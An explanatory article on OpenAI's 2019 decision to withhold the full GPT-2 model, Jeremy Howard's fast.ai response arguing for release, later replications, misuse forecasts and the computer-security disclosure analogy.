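# fast.ai's 2019 response to OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2

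## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and the reactions to it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because its staff feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Laboratories usually put their trained language models online at the time, so the decision started an argument over whether OpenAI was right, who should make such decisions, and on what evidence. The next day Jeremy Howard set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but reached no verdict. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a small non-profit that teaches and researches deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind GPT-2.

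### What GPT-2 was

A language model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it yields a probability for every candidate next word. The probability of a whole passage of n words is then a product:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. (GPT-2 works on fragments of words, but that makes no difference here.) To generate text, a program samples the next word from these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

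The probabilities depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. Training starts with random values and adjusts them gradually to raise the probability of the word that actually came next in the training text. Most of the dispute is about the final values, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small body of text to specialise it. Someone who has only the paper must pay to repeat the whole training.

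GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe training it on WebText, a collection of slightly over 8 million web documents totaling 40 gigabytes of text. Checking that many pages by hand would have cost too much, so they used pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points of approval from other users. They trained the model only to predict the next word. Its design was close to that of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, but it had more than ten times the parameters and was trained on more than ten times the data.

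The dispute was partly about how big an advance GPT-2 was, and the paper's results offer some support to both sides. The usual measure is perplexity. A score of 8.6 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage and requires a long stretch of context, the previous record was 99.8 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. On a test drawn from Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.5, and on a third benchmark, made of shuffled sentences, it did much worse than earlier systems. Overall, it set records on seven of eight such tests without any training specific to them.

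GPT-2 produced fluent text that was often false. The Next Web (2019) reprinted a sample in which a person supplied two sentences about the theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati. The model continued them in the form of a news report, which included a statement from a US Energy Secretary named Tom Hicks, though nobody by that name held the office. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 gave reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and admitted that the model had failures such as writing about fires burning under water.

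### What OpenAI released and what it kept back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a much smaller version of the model, code for sampling text from it, and the technical paper. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the dataset and the training code.

The misuses OpenAI listed were misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People could already do all of this, but OpenAI worried that a machine that writes passable prose would make it cheaper by removing the need to pay writers.

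OpenAI made modest claims for its decision, writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and expected only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people in the field more time to talk. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term "responsible disclosure" comes from, it means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. OpenAI also pointed to its charter of the year before, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce how much it published.

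OpenAI's February announcement gave no date for releasing anything more and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In an update that May, OpenAI set out a plan for staged release, in which it would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and check for harm between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, describes staged release as if OpenAI had adopted it in February. If it had, it did not tell the public, and some of the criticism below makes sense only with that in mind.

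| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from the larger models, part of WebText, a basic method for detecting GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and documentation |

(OpenAI miscounted at first, as its code repository acknowledges, so writing from early 2019 gives 117 and 345 million for the two smallest models.)

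From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models privately. Four universities and institutes studied them: Cornell on how readily people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute on use by extremists, Oregon on bias, and Texas at Austin on detection. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

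Some of the later findings weighed against release. OpenAI's six-month follow-up (2019) reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. In its final release post that November (2019), OpenAI cited the small difference in credibility between the full model and the 774-million version as a reason to go ahead. Readers had given their text scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million version. This is a sound argument for releasing the full model, given that the 774-million version was already public, but it does little to show that the 774-million version was safe to publish. A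 laboratory that reasons this way at every stage will tend to find that the next release adds little risk.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies had the worry behind withholding GPT-2 about far more capable models.

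### Release it now, or hold it back

MIT Technology Review (2019) described the first reactions as split between people who saw the decision as a smart precaution and people who saw it as a publicity stunt. According to Howard, academic researchers in natural language processing leaned towards the second view. Many thought that the model was nothing special because it was mainly a larger copy of a published one, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Yann LeCun, a well-known deep learning researcher, joked on Twitter that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

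Hugh Zhang argued for release in *Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI that he helped edit. Zhang believed that no AI laboratory had ever before refused to open-source its work for safety reasons. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, which act on the physical world, and deceptive ones, which act on people's minds. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, so he argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies. The restrictions must be strict because others will otherwise repeat any discovery within months or years. Deception, by contrast, depends on the victim's ignorance. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs very effectively when few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, but society was largely unharmed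 because everyone knew about Photoshop.

On this view the best defence against GPT-2 is to make its abilities as widely known as possible. There is a gap here, since knowledge of what a model can do is one thing and possession of its weights is another, and OpenAI's announcement had already spread the knowledge. Zhang saw the gap and gave several reasons why disclosure alone was too little:

- Researchers build on each other's work quickly only when they can start from the finished model. If a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow.
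- Artists and hobbyists make things from open models that reach people who would never read a research blog.
- Other scientists need to be able to check extraordinary results. Nobody doubted OpenAI, but it had earned that trust through earlier open work, and the next laboratory to announce a marvel behind closed doors might be lying.

Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's showcase sample, about English-speaking unicorns, gave the animals one horn in its first sentence and four in its second. Zhang would have accepted a short delay between the paper and the code for a deceptive technology that really was dangerous. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 met that description, Zhang wanted it to commit to a release date.

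Stanford student Eric Zelikman replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main fear was astroturfing, the manufacture of fake grassroots support. When the US Federal Communications Commission took public comments on net neutrality, somebody flooded it with fakes, which were recognizable because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could write any number of different short comments in reply to any article. This partly answers the point about the horns, because a two-sentence comment has no room to contradict itself and fake news had never needed to be consistent to spread.

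Zelikman also rejected the Photoshop comparison, arguing that people communicate mainly through language and use pictures mostly to illustrate what they say. A public that learned to distrust online text would therefore lose much more than one that learned to distrust photographs. Zelikman saw no good way to adapt. Websites could verify every user, but this would end anonymity. People could retreat into small circles of those they already trusted, which Zelikman thought would formalise echo chambers. Writing at greater length than a machine could sustain would work only until the machines improved.

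The two essays have much in common. Zelikman expected someone to put a working copy online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and conceded that the governments and corporations with most to gain from such a model could afford to build their own. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore only delay its spread, and the essays disagree about the value of that delay. Zhang thought it would mean months of lost research and set a bad precedent, while Zelikman thought it would give lawmakers a chance to act and let the field practise making rules on a case where a mistake would do little harm. Neither could show what would happen in those months. This is a bigger problem for Zelikman's argument, which depends on legislators acting quickly and gives no reason to expect that they would.

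AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, also favoured withholding the model, at least for a while. According to Packt Hub (2019), the group argued that the method investigators had used to catch fake net neutrality comments, searching for fixed patterns of words, would fail against text from GPT-2. It also worried about spear phishing, fraud by messages tailored to one victim, which two data scientists had already automated on Twitter in 2016 with a far weaker model. The group supported locking up truly dangerous AI, but only after verifying the threat and measuring its extent, and it wanted time for that review of GPT-2.

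### Objections to how OpenAI went about it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2019), an American digital-rights group known as EFF, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticized how OpenAI had made the decision. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks where EFF wanted a rigorous assessment. It had let a few journalists try the full model but not the researchers who could have tested those risks and looked for remedies, and it had set no date or plan for eventual release. It had also decided alone, in a field where a handful of rich laboratories already held most of the computing power and the habit of open publication was one of the few things pushing them to share. EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model, and to consult widely before making another such decision.

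Matt Gardner, a natural language processing researcher, made the point about journalists more harshly in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced. Gardner complained that reporters had seen the large model before the announcement but no researcher Gardner knew had, and took this as proof that OpenAI had deliberately inflated the story. The Next Web was less sure of the motive. Briefing selected reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, is ordinary practice. The Next Web instead blamed OpenAI's email to the reporters, half of which was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing text generators in general. Reporters merged the two topics, and the resulting headlines described OpenAI as having built an AI too dangerous to release, when OpenAI was unsure whether its model was dangerous. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to critics on Twitter that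 part of the idea was to have this conversation and find better approaches.

EFF's criticism has held up, and OpenAI's own conduct is the best evidence for it. Within three months OpenAI had announced a plan, and by August academic partners were working with the full model. Neither step required publishing the weights, so OpenAI could have taken both before contacting the press. But OpenAI could veto its partners' papers, even if only on safety grounds, so the partnerships still fell short of the independent scrutiny EFF had in mind.

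### Howard and fast.ai

Howard had helped to build the technology under debate. He had been president of Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, and had founded the email provider FastMail and then Enlitic, a company that applied deep learning to medical diagnosis. He left Enlitic in 2016 and announced fast.ai that October in *Launching fast.ai* (2016). He and his co-founder, the mathematician Rachel Thomas, wanted people outside the big laboratories to be able to use deep learning, and they offered a free online course that assumed only some knowledge of programming. Given that purpose, fast.ai had a stake in whether people without large budgets could get trained models.

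Howard's main research contribution bears directly on GPT-2. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) presented ULMFiT, a method for reusing a language model on new tasks. The first step trains the model to predict the next word in general text, in their case 103 million words of Wikipedia. This step needs the most computation, but one group can do it once for everyone. The second step continues the training on text from the relevant field, such as film reviews. In the last step, the user adds a small classifier and trains it with labelled examples, such as reviews marked favourable or unfavourable. On most of the six datasets tested, ULMFiT made 18 to 24% fewer errors than the best earlier systems. With only 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled examples.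 Howard developed and implemented the algorithm, while Sebastian Ruder ran the experiments and did the writing. They released the trained models and code publicly online.

Howard's speaker biography for the Linux Foundation overstates ULMFiT's role by placing it at the heart of all of today's major language models. ULMFiT used an older type of network than GPT-2, and Howard and Ruder credit a 2015 paper with first proposing to fine-tune a language model. But they showed that training a model once on general text and then adapting it with few additional resources worked across many tasks, and Zhang lists ULMFiT first among the models that led up to GPT-2.

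Howard also knew something about computer security, which his post would draw on. In January 2018 he had told a security conference, in *Some Thoughts on Deep Learning and Infosec* (2018), that the security profession was neglecting deep learning. He had also been warning for some time about the misuse of pre-trained language models. When GPT-2 appeared, he told The Verge, a technology news site, that machine-written prose could fill Twitter, email and the web and "drown out all other speech". Zelikman quoted that warning to support withholding the model. Howard was equally alarmed, but he used his post to work out the case for releasing it.

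## What Howard argued, and how his forecasts fared

Howard began with the academics who saw nothing new in GPT-2. He agreed that its algorithms were no real leap, but thought these academics had missed the point. Academics in the field reward new techniques, he wrote, while the wider public responds to surprise and to what a technology might do to society. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He also argued that, historically, showing that a problem can be solved has usually been harder than solving any particular engineering problem. His own warnings about language models were an example, since the broader community recognized the dangers only when OpenAI showed what the technology could do.

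If Howard was right about this, on 14 February OpenAI gave away the most valuable thing it had, the knowledge that a model this large can produce coherent pages of text by predicting the next word. A rival laboratory no longer had to risk its own budget to find that out. Howard did not draw that conclusion, although it supports release better than some of the arguments he did make. He also never answered the academics' complaint about hype, and went straight to whether OpenAI should release the model.

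Howard argued for release because he thought nobody else had made the case properly. OpenAI had already given its side to the press. Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, had asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling explanation of the opposite view, and Howard had read many attempts without finding one. He thought a fair reply had to engage with the extensive writing by OpenAI's researchers on the social effects of AI.

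He chose the report that he considered the most thorough, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, had since joined OpenAI and helped to decide how to release GPT-2. The report makes four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- Researchers should take seriously that their work can serve good and bad ends, let this influence what they study, and alert the relevant people when they foresee harm.
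- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

These recommendations don't settle whether a laboratory should publish a given model. OpenAI could fairly say that it had let the risk of misuse shape its decision and had borrowed an idea from computer security. It had done much less to involve outsiders, which was EFF's complaint. Peter Eckersley of EFF was one of the report's 26 authors. Howard concluded from the recommendations that the question needed people from several disciplines who knew the history of related fields, and he offered his post as a small contribution.

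### The cost of rebuilding GPT-2

OpenAI had said it feared that people would use large language models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale", meaning in large volumes. Howard misread the phrase as referring to the size of the model, and tried to work out how much bigger GPT-2 was and what the extra size would cost. The price of training is the right thing to consider when estimating how soon someone else could build a GPT-2, but it leaves out how release would help people who would never train a model. A spammer who downloads the weights pays only to run the model, which is cheap.

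The estimate starts from OpenAI's previous model, GPT, which by Howard's account took eight GPUs a month to train. (GPUs are graphics processors, the usual hardware for deep learning.) GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters. Howard guessed that OpenAI's methods had become faster but that the new model needed more passes through its data, and he let the two cancel out. That left ten times the work, or 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs each for $7.34 an hour on its spot market, so ten of them for 30 days would cost:

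10 × $7.34 × 720 hours ≈ $53,000

Howard rounded this to $50,000 and allowed for up to twice as much, since anyone copying the model would make mistakes. Someone in less of a hurry could buy eight GPUs at $500 to $1,300 each and a machine to hold them for about $10,000, then train the model in ten months for a total of around $20,000. Many organisations would pay less, because they already owned the hardware or could get free computing credits from Amazon or Google.

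One of these assumptions conflicts with the announcement Howard was responding to. His calculation leaves out the training data, which OpenAI had also increased more than tenfold. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it processes. If GPT-2 had gone through its data as many times as GPT went through its own, training it would have taken 100 times as much computation as training GPT and, at Howard's prices, would have cost about $530,000.

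But his figure turned out to be close. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the cost of the original run at about $43,000 in a note quoted by Willison (2026). He based this on 32 of Google's TPU chips, which are built for machine learning, running for seven days at $8 per chip per hour. Howard's errors must have roughly cancelled out. GPT-2 probably made fewer passes through its much larger dataset, and TPUs were probably cheaper for the same work than the GPUs he had priced. His argument was still weak, and the same method could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for another model.

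Howard also wrote that OpenAI had made its code available, but OpenAI had released only the sampling code. Withholding the rest added more to the work of copying GPT-2 than to the computing bill.

### The case for release, and the verdict

Given the cost, Howard thought withholding the model would have two effects. It would give everyone some time to prepare, because other organisations would probably need at least a couple of months to copy the model. He thought this was good, and compared release without warning to a zero-day attack in computer security. Withholding would also prevent small organisations without $100,000 or so to spend from using the technology at GPT-2's level. He thought this was bad, and based his case for release on it.

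Howard argued that the most serious attackers are the ones who can afford $100,000. He thought the most likely misuse was a foreign power spending that much to expand disinformation campaigns of the kind that US intelligence agencies had already documented. He could see only one practical defence, using the same tools to identify and push back against the disinformation, and he expected this to work much better if everyone affected could take part. He wrote that large groups of people had shown more power to create than to destroy, citing Wikipedia and open source software. He also argued that a tool nobody can try stays "abstract and mysterious", and that people need to know what it can and cannot do before making informed decisions about it.

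The part about defence fits badly with what Howard had told a reporter the day before. In The Verge's story, *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, Vincent (2019) quoted him as agreeing with OpenAI's Jack Clark that it was better to discuss such dangers before they arrived. Howard also warned that machine-written prose would be "impossible to filter". If so, giving everyone the model would not help them to identify the prose. They could still push back with it, but if the danger is that machine text drowns out everybody else, adding more makes the problem worse. The comparison with Wikipedia is also awkward, because its volunteers can undo a bad edit in seconds, while readers of a social network can't undo other people's posts.

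The argument about understanding is better, but it doesn't require publishing the full weights, because people could learn a lot about GPT-2 by typing into a web page that ran it. In May 2019 the developer Adam King launched such a page, Talk to Transformer, for the smaller models that OpenAI had released. OpenAI could have offered the same for the full model.

Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. He was sure that people would use it maliciously. He thought that releasing it would make this happen sooner, that withholding it would leave the people affected with fewer defences and less understanding, and that both outcomes were bad.

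### How long replication took

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made an early attempt to copy the full model. Leahy (2019) explained in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had never worked with this type of network or with TPUs before. He spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the expensive hardware, a TPU cluster more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and he trained the model on it for about a week. In June he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

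The copy was poor. Leahy had not seen OpenAI's training code and had to guess several settings. His first measurements were also wrong, partly because he had let test text mix with the training text. OpenAI helped him measure again, and in *Addendum* he reported a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Lower is better, and the copy did worse than both GPT-2, which had scored 8.6, and the record GPT-2 had broken. Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still decided not to release it, because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

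Two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience with language models either, did better that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study machine-written fake news. Their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, and they published its weights. They put the cost at about $50,000, which matches Howard's figure before he allowed for mistakes. But this is the estimated value of cloud computing that Google provided for free, and it excludes the students' labour. Like Howard, they argued that since others could build such models anyway, releasing theirs would help people defend against them.

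Howard's "at least a couple of months" was therefore correct as a minimum, since a good public copy took six months. Private copies came sooner, but it is hard to say by how much. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times GPT-2's size. None of them had published a model of GPT-2's full size. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, and the team behind Grover had also chosen staged release.

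Howard had assumed that once somebody could rebuild the model, it would soon be widely available. But for several months the people who could publish a copy chose not to, so OpenAI's decision delayed wide availability for longer than the cost of training alone would have, which counts in OpenAI's favour. A single team that disagrees can end such restraint, however. Gokaslan and Cohen were able to build their model from Grover's code, even though the Grover team had held back its largest models.

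Five years later, Clark (2024) suspected that the decision had backfired in this respect. He wrote in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that withholding GPT-2 had probably led people to build and release more models like it to prove OpenAI wrong. He named Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that withholding GPT-2 made such models easier to get. If OpenAI had published it in February, there would have been fewer copies because everyone could have downloaded the original.

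Cost, which worried Howard, is no longer a barrier to training a model as capable as GPT-2. In January 2026 Karpathy reported matching GPT-2 in about three hours for $73, a 600-fold reduction in cost over seven years. By March, a run of nanochat, his public project for training small models, took two hours and cost about $48. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists a later run of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same rental price. These runs use newer methods and data, so they produce different models that beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests. The $20 figure in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) applies only to the smallest GPT-2.

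### Whether the misuse came

Howard was sure that people would use GPT-2 maliciously. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This demonstration by researchers was not evidence that any extremist had tried to do so.

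OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat, and this gap especially affects Howard's forecast because he had a foreign power in mind. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, with state-backed groups at the top, but could see little of what those groups were doing. Watching online forums is a reasonable way to catch amateurs planning a spam campaign, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to discuss its plans there. The monitoring therefore provides decent evidence that GPT-2 did not set off a wave of amateur abuse in its first nine months, but very little evidence about what states did.

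In 2024 Clark wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects so far had been smaller than he had expected. In his judgement, the most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, filling the web with low-grade text to make money. Clark had helped make the original decision and had since moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and he gave no measurements of the harm. But his assessment goes against his earlier warnings, which makes it more believable.

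He also explained why the forecasts had gone wrong. OpenAI's staff had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, but very few groups have comparable skill and money. Misuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Howard's forecast has a similar weakness, since he also concentrated on the best-funded attacker, although Gokaslan and Cohen showed that his attacker needed much less skill than OpenAI had. Howard predicted that release would bring misuse forward but gave no date. Neither the monitoring nor Clark's account shows a surge in misuse after OpenAI published the full model, so any such effect was small enough to miss.

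The experience changed Clark's views on policy. He now thought that people who understand a technology can often foresee how others will misuse it, but are bad at predicting when, how much and how severely, which is a serious problem for anyone using such predictions to justify restrictions. He regretted that OpenAI had tested only some of its claims. For instance, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had tested nothing about impersonation. By 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to make developers get a licence to build AI systems, or to make it harder and more expensive to deploy large open models. He still supported a less noticed request in the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

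### Whom withholding delays

Howard was right that withholding a model does least against the attackers he feared most. A foreign power with $100,000 to spend can train its own, losing only a few months and money it would barely notice. A fraudster who can install software but cannot train a model has to wait until somebody publishes one, which took six months for OpenGPT-2 and nine for GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mainly attackers in their low and middle tiers.

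But he counted the exclusion of small organisations only as a loss, because he thought of them as defenders. A price that shuts out a local newspaper also shuts out a small-time fraudster. Whether excluding both is good overall depends on which would do more with the model, and Howard gave no evidence on this beyond his examples of Wikipedia and open source software. If Clark is right that the main disruption came from ordinary people making money with easy tools, small misusers matter more than Howard allowed for.

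Howard's view of defence also makes the purpose of the months of warning unclear. If people can only defend themselves by using the model, they can't do much to prepare without it. One solution, which the post does not discuss, is to give the model to defenders first. OpenAI began to do this in May 2019, when it offered the larger models to partners working on defences. That answers part of Howard's case, since some defenders could start work while attackers who couldn't train a model themselves had to wait. Howard could reply that he wanted everyone affected to take part in the defence, and that a laboratory can't pick those people in advance. OpenAI's four research partners were far fewer than that. But to justify publishing the weights, he would have needed some reason to think that many volunteers with GPT-2 could do more against a disinformation campaign than a few well-chosen teams,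 and the post gives little beyond the analogy with Wikipedia.

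## Whether the zero-day comparison holds

Howard put zero-day threats in the title of his post but gave them only a paragraph. The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program has to get it fixed without handing it to attackers. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, which OpenAI called by its other name, responsible disclosure:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
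2. The vendor writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and distributes it to users.
3. The researcher publishes the details, so that other people can check them and learn from them.

Disclosure normally has a deadline, because a vendor who knew the flaw would stay secret would have little reason to hurry. By industry convention, as Anthropic summarised it in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the details become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the vendor finishes early. The 45 days give users time to install the patch.

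A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about yet, or an attack that uses one, so the vendor has had zero days to prepare. Howard used the term more loosely, for what happens when somebody releases full details without first helping people prepare. Strictly speaking, a researcher who does that makes attacks possible but doesn't carry one out. But it was clear he meant that nobody could be prepared for a tool like GPT-2 if it appeared without warning. He was not sure he wanted to promote a norm that "zero-day threats are OK in AI".

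This passage is odd in a case for release because it supports delay. The delay it supports is limited, though, since coordinated disclosure ends in publication.

### Fitting GPT-2 to the pattern

GPT-2 could exploit people's habit of treating fluent prose as a sign that a person took the trouble to write it. Government agencies read public comments and shoppers trust reviews partly because faking them in large numbers used to take a lot of work. If that habit, rather than an error in code, is the flaw, GPT-2 is the exploit, the working tool that takes advantage of it. OpenAI therefore handled disclosure in an unusual order. It told everyone about the flaw on the first day, including any attackers paying attention, and held back only the exploit.

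It is hard to say whom OpenAI should have told first, because nobody is responsible for the public's reading habits in the way a vendor is responsible for its software. Social networks, email providers, newspapers and election officials each control a small part of the problem. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI discussed GPT-2 with companies that disinformation campaigns might target and with activists who work on online abuse. Those discussions were probably as close as anyone could get to a private report to the vendor, but none of the people consulted could fix the flaw for everyone else.

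There was no real patch either, since nothing could remove the flaw the way a corrected line of code does. Platforms could try to detect machine-written text or verify their users, and readers could become more suspicious. These measures help to varying degrees, and some have serious drawbacks, such as the loss of anonymity that Zelikman had pointed out.

Without a patch, it's unclear when the waiting period should end. OpenAI had set no date. When it published the full model that November, it also released a better detector, but it did not claim that anyone had finished preparing.

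### When publication helps defenders

The most careful treatment of this comparison is Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). It argues that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether the conditions behind them held in AI. Dafoe was also an author of the earlier *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended that AI researchers borrow good practice from fields such as computer security.

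"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" examines whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication matters most to people who can apply a result but couldn't have produced it. In the case of model weights, these are people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. The same two factors apply to defenders, but their benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how difficult or expensive it is to distribute.

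Software flaws do well on nearly all of these. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, which let anyone with one ordinary key to a building work out the key that opened every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible, though publishing was normal in computer security, the researcher's own field.

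They thought that AI misuse would often resemble the locks, or be worse, because AI systems can stand in for people. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Similarly, readers who are warned that online text may be fake have to doubt everything they read, including what is true.

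Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common defence that publishing is fine because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good reply to the argument that GPT-2 was cheap to replicate, especially since several groups that had replicated it withheld their copies for months.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. The paper includes no measurements and deliberately leaves out how openness benefits science and the economy, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2. It does undermine any general presumption that openness is safer.

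Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Howard largely about who does the defending. They had in mind companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and gain little from someone else's weights because they could build a language model themselves. Howard had in mind the broader community of people affected, who couldn't build one. If the large platforms do most of the defending, Howard's argument is much weaker.

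### The same analogy, used for release

The team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, took the opposite lesson from computer security. They argued that attackers could easily build their own model, that defenders need to understand an attack to stop it, and that "security through obscurity", a common criticism of systems that rely on secrecy instead of sound defences, does not work. The team published its code but at first gave the larger models' weights only to researchers who asked by email. It released them to everyone several months later.

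Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness, and he too cited security research. Aaron Gokaslan, who co-built OpenGPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was taking several months.

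Gokaslan's comparison is fair as a complaint about the missing deadline, but software researchers can wait a month because that is often long enough to write a patch. Nobody could say how long preparing for GPT-2 would take. Even OpenAI used its critics' language when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once the smaller models were public, because determined people could replicate the rest. People therefore cited computer security to argue both for waiting and for publishing at once, and the analogy isn't enough to choose between them without evidence about the defences.

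### Whether defenders needed the generator

Howard's claim that the only practical defence was to use the same tools can be tested, at least for detection. The Grover team found that its largest model could identify text from the Grover family with 92% accuracy, and concluded that the best defence against a generator was the generator itself. But Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and that it recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. These figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly. OpenAI's own comparison is better evidence against the Grover team's conclusion, because RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 of similar size when both were trained as detectors.

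To train such a detector, a defender needs examples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI published a large set of them in May 2019, including text from the full model, six months before it released that model's weights. Detectors trained only on the smaller models' text did worse on text from the larger ones, so defenders needed the full model's text, which only OpenAI could provide, but they did not need the model itself.

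Howard's position is stronger against an attacker who modifies the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged, one of OpenAI's simpler detection methods fell to 76% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A defender with the weights could fine-tune GPT-2 in many ways and train a detector on the output. But an attacker with the weights can also keep generating text until some of it gets past the detector. The Grover team found that text that had got past its detector was harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on a lot of it.

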